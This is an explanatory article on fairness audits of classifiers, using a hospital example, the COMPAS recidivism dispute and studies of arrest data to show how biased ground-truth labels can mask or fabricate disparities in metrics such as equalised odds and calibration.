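# Label bias and algorithmic bias: whether a fairness audit can tell a biased ground truth from a biased classifier

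## What a fairness audit compares, and what the label stands for

A classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past cases, that sorts people into categories, such as likely or unlikely to repay a loan. A fairness audit checks whether the rule works equally well for different groups, such as women and men. The auditor runs the classifier on cases with recorded outcomes and compares its predictions with those outcomes separately for each group. People often call a disparity found this way "algorithmic bias".

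That phrase refers to the algorithm, but the recorded outcomes also depend on what people did, such as whether a doctor diagnosed a disease or a police officer made an arrest. If these records are wrong more often for one group than for another, the audit can make an unfair classifier look fair or a fair one look unfair, with no sign of a problem in the calculations.

Every audit involves four quantities:

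- G, the group a person belongs to.
- Y, the recorded label: the outcome written in the data, such as a diagnosis, an arrest or a callback for a job interview. Developers train on it and auditors score against it.
- Ŷ, the prediction: 1 if the classifier flags the person, 0 if it does not.
- Y*, the target: the thing the decision is really about, such as illness, offending or ability.

The auditor has G, Y and Ŷ for the people in the file. Y* is usually missing, and often nobody has ever observed it.

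In some settings the label and the target are the same thing. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of fairness work at Facebook, notes that a website can measure perfectly whether a user clicks a button. A bullying label, however, is one reviewer's judgement of a post. For a subset of posts, the Facebook team therefore collected a further judgement from an expert in the written policy and treated that as the truth. The expert's judgement can serve as Y* for testing whether reviewers apply the policy as written, but not for testing whether the policy defines bullying sensibly.

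Often the label is a proxy label, which measures something other than the target, as when a hospital uses the cost of a patient's care to stand in for how ill the patient is. Researchers disagree on whether a badly chosen proxy counts as biased labelling. Bakalar and colleagues leave the choice of label out of their definition, while Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, include it as a "construct gap". The wider definition suits an auditor better because a poor proxy and a poor measurement both make the label Y differ from the target Y*, and by more for some people than for others.

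A label can even be the output of another model. *False Confidence* (2026) audited software that outlines the neck vertebrae on MRI scans. Experts drew some of the reference outlines, and a model trained on their work produced the rest. A new model trained on the same expert outlines produces outlines closer to the machine-made ones than to the experts' own. Scoring against the machine-made outlines overstated accuracy by about 8 points on a 100-point overlap scale and could reverse the conclusion about fairness.

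### The metrics, and which of them need a label

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", which has not improved much since. The definitions below follow *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, except that the chapter uses a single Y and calls it the target, whereas here Y means only the value recorded in the data file.

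- The base rate of a group is the share of its members with a positive outcome. The recorded base rate is P(Y = 1 | G = g) and the true one is P(Y* = 1 | G = g).
- The true positive rate is the share of positives that the classifier flags: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g).
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g).
- Demographic parity holds when the classifier flags the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
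- Equalised odds holds when the true positive rates match and the false positive rates match: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Calibration by group holds when people with the same score S have the same rate of positive outcomes whatever their group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B). A stricter version also requires that this rate equal s, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out positive.

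A "positive" outcome can be a bad one, such as disease in a medical screen or default in a loan-default model. Readers who forget this confuse false positives with false negatives.

Demographic parity is the only one of these fairness criteria that an auditor can compute without a label. The others all use the label, Y, and the "actual positives" in an audit report are people whom somebody recorded as positive.

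Demographic parity avoids relying on a possibly biased label, but it also ignores everything the label was supposed to capture. *Classification* describes a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. The company satisfies demographic parity, but the careless hiring gives the second group a poor track record. Bakalar and colleagues reject the criterion for content moderation on similar grounds, because it would mean removing an equal fraction of every group's posts however much bullying each group engaged in. Auditors therefore return to the label, because they have nothing else in the file that records who should have been flagged.

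### Label bias, model bias and selection bias

Label bias occurs when the gap between the recorded label and the target is systematically larger, or runs in a different direction, for one group. Type 2 diabetes in England is an example. *Risk factors for pre-diabetes and undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in England* (2024), a bulletin from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), draws on a health survey that took blood samples from a cross-section of adults, which made it possible to count people whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range but who had no diagnosis. Of all adults with the disease, 30% were undiagnosed. The share was 50% among those aged 16 to 44 and 27% among those aged 75 and over. An audit that uses diagnoses to compare a diabetes screening tool's performance across age groups therefore relies on records that miss half of the younger adults with the disease.

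Those undiagnosed people are hidden positives, meaning that they are positive on the target but recorded as negative. The percentages are group error rates of the labels, in this case P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, G = g), the probability that a true positive in group g is recorded as negative. The rate of the opposite mistake, recording a true negative as positive, is P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, G = g). Both mistakes occur in practice. Li and colleagues cite evidence that pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. They also cite collections of tweets in which annotators were more likely to mark posts in African American English as offensive, which adds false positives to the labels.

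Li and colleagues define label bias more compactly, as a difference between groups in P(Y* = Y), the overall probability that label and target agree. The same diabetes survey shows why it is safer to keep the two error rates separate. ONS found that, among people with the disease, similar percentages were undiagnosed in Black and Asian ethnic groups and in White, Mixed and Other groups. By the error-rate definition, the diagnoses contain many errors but no label bias by ethnicity. Yet undiagnosed diabetes affected 5% of all Black and Asian adults and 2% of the others, because the disease is more common among the former. If nobody is wrongly diagnosed with diabetes, label and target agree for 95% of the first population and 98% of the second, which counts as bias under the compact definition. That definition can also miss a bias, because agreement is equal if doctors over-diagnose one group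 exactly as often as they under-diagnose another.

Model bias is a disparity that the classifier produces beyond what is already in its labels. It is easiest to see when the labels are beyond dispute. In *Facial Recognition Technologies*, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the face-search software that British police use to compare images of unknown people with custody photographs. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers whose identities it knew. It ran 3,914 searches for people whose picture was not in the database, so any match above the threshold had to be false. With the match threshold at 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The labels did not depend on a doctor's or police officer's judgement, and the database of about 180,000 images was balanced by ethnicity and gender, so the software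 produced the disparity. The disparity also depends on the threshold the police choose. At 0.9 there were no false positives for anyone, but the software found the right person less often for Black subjects (87%) than for white (91%) or Asian subjects (98%). The Home Office said in its *Summary* (2025) of the test that it had procured a different algorithm.

Selection bias is distortion that arises because some people are more likely than others to be in the data. UK Biobank, a large British health study, invited nine million people, and according to *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* only 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* compares these volunteers with the census population eligible to join. In the census 9.3% reported poor health, compared with 4.4% of the volunteers, although the volunteers were about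 three and a half years older on average. Even if every volunteer answered truthfully, the base rate of poor health in the sample is about half that of the eligible population.

Selection can also leave people in the data without a label. This is the problem of selective labels, where an outcome is observed only for people who received a certain decision. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge granted bail, and a bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers filling in the missing labels with a second model's predictions. The measured disparity then depends on how wrong those predictions are.

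These faults are worth separating because they do not do equal harm. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) damaged training data in two ways, by removing people from the disadvantaged group and by changing some of that group's positive labels to negative. The false labels widened the gap in true positive rates considerably more than the missing people did. Collecting more data, the usual advice when a group fares badly, addresses only the shortage of people.

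### Random error is a different problem

Not all wrong labels are biased labels. A clerk who mistypes one entry in fifty, whoever the patient is, produces random label error. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, explain why the distinction matters. When mistakes fall completely at random within a group, a model may need more examples, but it can still learn the correct boundary between ill and healthy. It will then look worse on the test than it is, because the test marks some of its right answers as wrong. If one group's records are noisier, the audit will report a gap in performance that may not exist. (On the error-rate definition that difference in noise is itself a label bias, though a milder one than the kind that runs in one direction.)

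A classifier learns the systematic mistakes in its training labels. If doctors regularly miss a disease in women whose symptoms differ from men's, a classifier trained on their diagnoses learns to miss it too, and a test set labeled by the same doctors counts the miss as correct. Petersen and colleagues call this undetectable from the test data. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately created the problem in a set of face images by corrupting the reference outlines, and kept clean copies for comparison. When the corruption level was raised from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups appeared to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0%, but measured against the clean copies it grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect".

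### One set of records, two possible worlds

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to flag patients who may have an illness, and an auditor checks it on two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. The recorded label is a diagnosis in the patient's notes. The upper part of the table shows everything the auditor can see or calculate. The last four rows describe two situations, either of which would have produced those records.

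| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded as ill | 400 | 300 |
| Recorded as ill and flagged | 320 | 240 |
| Recorded as healthy | 600 | 700 |
| Recorded as healthy and flagged | 60 | 70 |
| True positive rate, from the records | 320/400 = 0.80 | 240/300 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate, from the records | 60/600 = 0.10 | 70/700 = 0.10 |
| World 1: people who are ill | 400 | 300 |
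| World 1: ill but undiagnosed | 0 | 0 |
| World 2: people who are ill | 400 | 400 |
| World 2: ill but undiagnosed | 0 | 100 |

The auditor reports equalised odds. The classifier flags 380 people in A and 310 in B, so demographic parity fails. Of the people it flags, 84% in A and 77% in B have a diagnosis, so a flag is a slightly weaker predictor of diagnosis in B. Given the records, this second failure is unavoidable. *Classification* proves that when base rates differ, a classifier that makes any false positives cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values. Most auditors would accept this and pass the classifier.

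In world 1 they would be right to, because group B is healthier than group A, the notes are accurate, and the shortfall of 70 flags reflects a smaller number of ill people.

In world 2 the groups are equally ill. Every diagnosis in the notes is correct, but 100 people in B have the illness and no diagnosis, perhaps because they see a doctor less often or because their symptoms do not match the textbook. The records therefore omit a quarter of B's ill patients and none of A's. This is label bias on a realistic scale, since an even larger share of diabetes cases in England is undiagnosed. The 0.80 for group B now covers only the patients whom doctors had diagnosed. The rate for all 400 depends on how many of the other 100 the classifier flagged, which cannot be determined from the notes because they list all 100 as healthy.

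With two groups, two labels and two predictions, the audit uses eight counts: 320, 80, 60 and 540 for group A, and 240, 60, 70 and 630 for group B. Every metric defined above, apart from the true base rate, is a function of these counts, which are identical in the two worlds. *Classification* points out that criteria of this kind generally cannot identify what caused a disparity. Here the audit finds no disparity in error rates, and that finding may or may not be true. To tell which world group B's patients are in, the auditor would need information beyond the eight counts.

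## Two explanations of a gap between groups: real differences or biased records

In the hospital example, either fewer people are ill in group B than in group A, or doctors have missed some of the illness in B. An auditor who finds a gap between groups in real data has the same two explanations to choose from, and should write out both before looking for evidence.

For one group, let p be the true base rate, m the share of true positives that the records miss, and f the share of true negatives that the records wrongly list as positive. The recorded base rate is then:

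P(Y = 1) = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

In the real-differences explanation, p differs between the groups but m and f do not. The records may still contain many errors, but equal error rates cannot create a gap. They only shrink a true one, because the recorded gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). In the biased-records explanation, m or f differs between the groups, so the records can show a gap where p is the same or no gap where p differs.

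The data file contains only the left-hand side of this equation. Evidence for a real difference has to come from a measure independent of the record keepers, such as a blood test for everyone in a random sample. To establish that the records are biased, researchers have to show that the same condition or act is more likely to be recorded in one group than in the other.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these explanations concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

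ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a defendant as a recidivist if the records showed a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. The table rearranges their counts.

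| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (recorded base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| False positive rate: no new arrest, but scored 5 or more | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: new arrest, but scored 4 or less | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Predictive value: scored 5 or more, and had a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

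ProPublica's case rested on the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were more likely to have a low one. (Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important fault in the two-year files, so the base rates in particular are approximate.)

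Northpointe replied that these were the wrong rates to compare. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that the company argued for predictive parity, which holds when the same share of higher-risk defendants reoffends in each group. COMPAS roughly meets this test, as the last row of the table shows.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended the tool on the related ground of calibration. In their reanalysis, 29% of low-scoring white defendants and 35% of low-scoring Black defendants had a new arrest. The shares were 53% and 56% for medium scores and 73% and 75% for high ones. The score also ranked people about equally well in each group. The chance that a randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant without one was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for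 Black defendants.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed them for people on probation or parole, and that the reporters had merged medium scores with high ones. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the two rates grew.

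### Why unequal base rates rule out equal errors

Both sides had calculated their figures correctly. Chouldechova showed that the figures had to conflict, using a formula that links the false positive rate (FPR) to the base rate (p), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR).

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, Np are positive, and the classifier correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the number of negatives, N(1 − p), gives:

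FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. If COMPAS had the same PPV and FNR for Black defendants as it has for white defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still be 1.06 × 0.69 × 0.52, or about 38%, so most of the gap would remain. Chouldechova calculates that closing the gap while keeping the predictive values equal would require the tool to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who are later rearrested.

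Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They consider three conditions: the stricter version of calibration by group, the same average score for positives in both groups, and the same average score for negatives in both groups.

Let x be the average score of the positives and y the average score of the negatives. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of positives, so px + (1 − p)y = p. Rearranging gives:

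y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the data come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

When recorded base rates differ, unequal error rates or unequal predictive values are therefore weak evidence of model bias.

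### Both sides used rearrest as the truth

In these calculations, p is the recorded base rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest. The mathematics holds for any yes-or-no outcome and does not explain why the base rates differ.

Everyone in the dispute used arrest as the label. ProPublica counted new arrests, following a definition from one of Northpointe's studies. Flores and colleagues tested calibration against rearrest, and Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as "future arrest". But the tool is meant to predict a new offence, according to the Northpointe guide that ProPublica cites. Someone who reoffends without being caught is a hidden positive, and the audit counts a high score for that person as a mistake.

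Chouldechova raises this problem at the end of her paper. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, and warns that fairness assessments may mislead if offenders in one group are more likely to be caught. (Later researchers reanalysed COMPAS with hidden reoffending in mind.)

Flores and colleagues acknowledge that rearrest rates reflect the justice system as well as defendants' behaviour, but they conclude that the difference in average scores mostly indicates "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism". That conclusion requires m and f to be about the same for Black and white defendants, and a calibration test cannot check this because it uses the same arrests.

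Adjusting for other variables does not solve the problem either. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. When Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, the current charge and the number of prior offences on record, the ratio fell to 1.7. But a criminal record also depends on policing. If police are more likely to arrest one group for the same acts, its members will have longer records, and adjusting for those records will remove from the estimate part of a disparity that the police created.

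### Two assumptions about the world behind the records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that many disagreements about fairness metrics come from unstated assumptions about what nobody can observe. They distinguish a "construct space", which holds the qualities a decision ought to depend on, from an "observed space", which holds the measurements. In college admissions, an applicant's perseverance is in the construct space, and their score on a perseverance questionnaire is in the observed space. Each space has a distance between people (d in the construct space, d′ in the observed space), which is small when two people are alike for the purpose of the decision.

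They call the first assumption "what you see is what you get". It holds if there is a way g of measuring people such that, for any two people x and y,

|d(x, y) − d′(g(x), g(y))| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Measurement then barely changes how far apart any two people are.

The second assumption is "we're all equal". It holds if, for any two groups X₁ and X₂ in the construct space,

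W(X₁, X₂) < ε

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance you would have to move the members of one group to make its distribution match the other's. A small W means the groups have nearly the same mix of true qualities.

Friedler and colleagues mostly discuss inputs such as exam scores, but both assumptions can be restated for outcomes. "What you see is what you get" then means that Y equals Y* for nearly everyone, and "we're all equal" means that p is nearly the same in every group.

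Each assumption suits different metrics. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the measurements are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar measurements similarly also treats truly similar people similarly. They add that a yes-or-no decision can never fully achieve this, because some nearly identical people will fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Equalised odds and calibration, which rely on the label, also suit the assumption that the measurements are accurate.

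If the groups are truly equal, demographic parity is the suitable metric. Any difference in how often the classifier flags them must then come from the records, the model or chance. If the groups are not equal, enforcing parity discriminates against the group that does better on the true quality, because its members receive worse decisions than less qualified members of the other group.

World 1 of the hospital example fits the first assumption, so the auditor can trust the equal error rates. World 2 fits the second, so the auditor should instead investigate the unequal number of flags (380 and 310).

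The two assumptions can both be true or both be false, because one is about the link between people and their records and the other is about people alone. Both are true if the groups are equal and their records are accurate, and both are false if the groups differ and the records exaggerate the difference. Friedler and colleagues explicitly allow for the second case.

### The evidence for real differences

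Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give a general reason to expect unequal error rates even without bias. Suppose a court knows every defendant's exact risk of reoffending, which is either 60% or 10%, and flags everyone at 60%. The higher-risk group includes 500 of 1,000 younger defendants and 200 of 1,000 older defendants.

Among the younger defendants, 200 of those flagged and 450 of those not flagged will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200/650, or 31%. Among the older defendants, the numbers are 80 and 720, so the rate is 80/800, or 10%. The rate is about three times as high for younger defendants, even though the court knew everyone's risk perfectly and applied the same rule to all of them.

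In the Broward data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of this outcome. It ranked risk about equally well for Black and white defendants, but with one risk threshold for everyone, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then made the risk estimates for Black defendants less precise by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. The false positive rates became equal only when the estimates for Black defendants were barely better than chance, so a model with equal false positive rates can be a worse model.

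This argument holds only if the recorded difference in risk is real. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this, and call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They trust data on arrests for violent crime more than data on other arrests.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, set out the usual case for that view. The racial mix of attackers described by victims of violent crime in surveys roughly matches that of people arrested. These descriptions are independent evidence because they do not depend on whom the police chose to arrest. Earlier studies also found that police were at least as likely to arrest white violent offenders as Black ones. Officers also have less discretion over violent crimes than over minor ones.

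Fogliato and colleagues then tested the assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
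| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

The Black column is lower for every offence. It should be higher if arrests exaggerated violent offending by Black people relative to white people. Taken alone, these figures suggest that violent arrests understate the difference in offending between the groups.

Much of the gap in arrest rates comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but pooling the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people in heavily policed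 Black neighbourhoods may be less willing to help the police, but they cannot tell which from their data.

They conclude that arrest is a biased measure of offending even for violent crime. For an audit of the whole state, this is label bias whatever its cause, because a larger share of Black offenders are hidden positives. A model trained on arrests from both cities would also underestimate the risk from the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis.

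The study is a limited test of COMPAS because its rates are per offence, whereas the COMPAS label records whether a person had any arrest in two years. People who offend repeatedly therefore have several chances to be caught. If those chances were independent, the overall rates in the table would mean that about 91% of white offenders and 80% of Black offenders had at least one arrest after three offences. The data also omit crimes that nobody reported to the police. Victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019, and Black victims were generally more likely to report. More reporting and fewer arrests could partly cancel out, which might explain why the racial mix of arrests still resembles the mix in victim surveys.

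### The evidence for biased records

The case for biased records is strongest for offences that police find by looking for them. A robbery usually has a victim who can call the police, but the buyer and seller in a drug sale both want to keep it secret, so whether the sale leads to an arrest depends heavily on where officers are and whom they search.

Surveys can help here because researchers can ask people about drug use and sales whether or not the police caught them, then compare the answers with arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who argue against reading unequal error rates as bias, accept the finding of a 2006 study by Ramchand and colleagues that minorities who commit drug crimes are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same offences. In the notation above, m is smaller for minorities, so a model trained on drug arrests will overstate their risk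 relative to that of white people.

The same arrests then enter people's criminal records. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a Black and a white defendant who have made the same number of drug sales. The Black defendant is likely to have more arrests for them, so a tool that counts past arrests will rate that defendant as riskier. A model that includes race can learn to give those arrests less weight if the outcome label is accurate, but not if the label is biased too.

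Police deployment can produce biased records even if every officer treats everyone alike. Suppose that 100 drug offences take place each month in each of two districts. Police patrol the first heavily and record 50 of its offences, and they patrol the second lightly and record 10. If the department assigns patrols based on these numbers, it will keep sending most of them to the first district, and the next month's records will seem to confirm the choice. Corbett-Davies and Goel, citing Lum and Isaac (2016), describe this feedback as a particularly harmful form of label bias.

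Some police have taken the concern seriously. *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, an article by researchers in The Appeal, mentions a department that cancelled its contract for the crime-prediction software PredPol. An internal committee had found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime, and it worried about the effect on minority neighbourhoods. That worry was a judgement about risk and does not measure how biased the department's records were.

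### Both explanations in one dataset

The evidence on violent crime and the evidence on drugs do not contradict each other, because they concern different records. ProPublica's main label combined these records, counting a new arrest for either assault or drug possession as recidivism. The bias may run in opposite directions for the two offenses, and the net effect depends on how many arrests of each kind the data contain.

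A real difference and a recording difference can also add up. If there are no false records, the recorded base rate is p(1 − m), so the ratio between two groups' recorded rates is the ratio of their true rates multiplied by the ratio of their chances of being recorded. In Broward County the recorded ratio was 51% to 39%, or about 1.3. Here are three ways to produce it:

- Black defendants reoffended 1.3 times as often, and police caught reoffenders in both groups equally often.
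- Both groups reoffended equally often, and police were 1.3 times as likely to catch a Black reoffender.
- Black defendants reoffended 1.14 times as often, and police were also 1.14 times as likely to catch them.

A fourth possibility is that police were less likely to catch Black reoffenders, as the assault figures suggest, in which case the true ratio is above 1.3. An auditor should estimate how much of the gap each explanation accounts for, separately for each kind of offence and each place where the data allow it.

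### When the record is accurate and the difference is unjust

Even if an auditor could measure Y* perfectly and found a real difference between groups, people could still object to that difference. Suppose asthma is more common in one part of a city because the council let companies build factories there. The diagnoses are correct and the classifier predicts them well, but the difference between neighbourhoods is the result of an injustice.

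Mayson's law review article *Bias In, Bias Out* applies this reasoning to risk assessment in criminal justice. She argues that all prediction projects the past forward, so an unequal past will produce unequal predictions whether a judge or an algorithm makes them. Equalising an algorithm's outputs does not change the conditions that led to the difference. She also doubts that anyone can correct for biased arrests this way, because doing so requires knowing true offending rates, which are generally unknown.

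Her recommendation depends on the quality of the records. If no data fairly represent serious crime, she argues, courts have no basis for predicting it and should not predict "any arrest" instead because it is easier to measure. If the data are fair, courts should address the disparity in how they respond to risk. They could offer support to high-risk people, whom they now tend to restrain.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in recidivism are a product of past social and economic discrimination, but they do not think this makes the risk estimates wrong. They would keep the estimates as accurate as possible and let policymakers decide what to do with them. They usually start with a single risk threshold for everyone. In their example, equalising false positive rates would mean detaining white defendants at a lower level of risk than Black defendants. They expect this to harm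 both groups, because some lower-risk white defendants would go to jail and Black communities would bear more of the crime committed by higher-risk defendants whom the court released.

Friedler and colleagues point out that someone can adopt the assumption that "we're all equal" for moral reasons, without believing that the groups are the same today. A college might decide that differences in applicants' results come from schools and neighbourhoods the applicants did not choose, and that it should therefore treat the groups as equal. The mathematics is the same as if the groups really were equal, but no better measurement of the applicants could prove the college wrong, because it has decided which differences should count.

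Whether a higher false positive rate harms a group depends on what happens to the people the classifier flags. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the range of permitted sentences. With ProPublica's rates and a range of 10 months, Black defendants who had no new arrest would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who had none. Chouldechova contrasts this with tools meant to direct help to people at high risk, where a high score can be a benefit. With such a tool, the same scores and error rates would give Black defendants more help.

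## What biased labels do to each fairness metric

In world 2 of the hospital example, group B's recorded true positive rate of 0.80 leaves out 100 ill people who have no diagnosis. The notes do not show how many of them the classifier flagged. A later section covers what an auditor can conclude without that number.

Suppose the classifier flagged 10 of the 100 ill people listed as healthy. It then flagged 250 of the 400 ill people in group B, so the group's true positive rate is 0.625 and the records hid a gap of 17.5 percentage points between the groups. The false positive rate does not reveal this gap, because it is 0.10 with either set of labels. The audit counted 70 flags among 700 people listed as healthy, and removing the 100 ill people and their 10 flags leaves 60 among 600. The shares flagged, 38% in A and 31% in B, do not change either.

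### When the records miss positives

If a group's records contain no false positives, its true positive rate on the target is a weighted average:

TPR* = (1 − m) × TPR + m × h

Here TPR is the rate from the records, m is the share of positives the records miss, and h is the share of those hidden positives the classifier flags. For group B, the true rate is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.625. When some positives are hidden, the recorded rate is correct only if the classifier flags hidden positives as often as recorded ones.

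Now suppose the classifier flags 80 of the 100. It then treats the two groups identically, flagging 320 of 400 ill people and 60 of 600 healthy people in each. But the notes list those 80 patients as healthy, so the audit counts them as false alarms. The table compares the two cases for group B.

| Group B | 10 of 100 flagged: records | 10 of 100 flagged: truth | 80 of 100 flagged: records | 80 of 100 flagged: truth |
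|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 31% | 31% | 38% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Predictive value of a flag | 77% | 81% | 63% | 84% |
| Accuracy (share of predictions that are right) | 87% | 79% | 80% | 86% |

Group A's figures are 38%, 0.80, 0.10, 84% and 86% in both cases. When the classifier flags 10 of the hidden positives, it passes the audit although it is unfair to group B, and its measured accuracy is slightly higher for B than for A. When it flags 80, it is fair on every row, but it fails the audit because the audit finds twice as many false alarms in B as in A.

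The reason doctors missed the illness largely determines which case an auditor faces. If patients had trouble getting a diagnostic appointment, their symptoms may look like those of diagnosed patients, and a classifier with data on those symptoms can identify them. If their symptoms were unusual, the classifier has probably learned to miss these patients too.

### When the records contain false positives

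Wrongly diagnosing healthy people as ill mainly affects the recorded true positive rate. Suppose that 60 of group A's 600 healthy people have a wrong diagnosis, so the notes list 460 people as ill. If the classifier flags 6 of the 60, the same 10% as for other healthy people, the recorded true positive rate is 326/460, or 0.71, when the true rate is 0.80. The recorded false positive rate is 54/540, or 0.10, which is correct.

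If the classifier has learned the doctors' mistake, it might flag 48 of the 60 misdiagnosed healthy people. It then flags 102 of all 600 healthy people, a false positive rate of 0.17. But measured against the recorded diagnoses, its true positive rate is 368/460, or 0.80, and its false positive rate is 54/540, or 0.10, so nothing looks wrong. An offensive-language filter could fail the same way if it learned from annotators who too readily marked posts in African American English as offensive.

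### Training a classifier to satisfy a criterion

Developers also use fairness criteria as constraints, looking for the best decision rule among those that satisfy, say, equal true positive rates. If the training labels are biased, the rule may satisfy the criterion on the records but fail it on the target. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out when this happens.

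In their model a firm accepts or rejects applicants from two groups. Each applicant has a score x, and the firm sets a threshold for each group. Let γ(x) be the probability that someone with score x is qualified. Earlier decision makers recognised only some of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group b, so the training data show

γ̂_b(x) = βγ_b(x), with β between 0 and 1

In the notation above, β is 1 − m. Because β is the same at every score, the records miss strong and weak applicants equally often.

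Under this assumption, a rule that satisfies demographic parity or equal true positive rates on the biased data also satisfies that criterion on the true labels. The same is not true of equal false positive rates. Labeling some qualified people in group b as unqualified at random doesn't change the distribution of scores among those still labeled qualified, so any threshold admits the same share of them. But the mislabeled people's high scores distort the distribution from which the firm calculates the group's false positive rate.

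Liao and Naghizadeh also consider errors that favour the advantaged group by recording some of its unqualified members as qualified. Demographic parity and equal false positive rates still hold under these errors, but equal true positive rates in general do not. Either kind of error can therefore cause a classifier to violate equalised odds.

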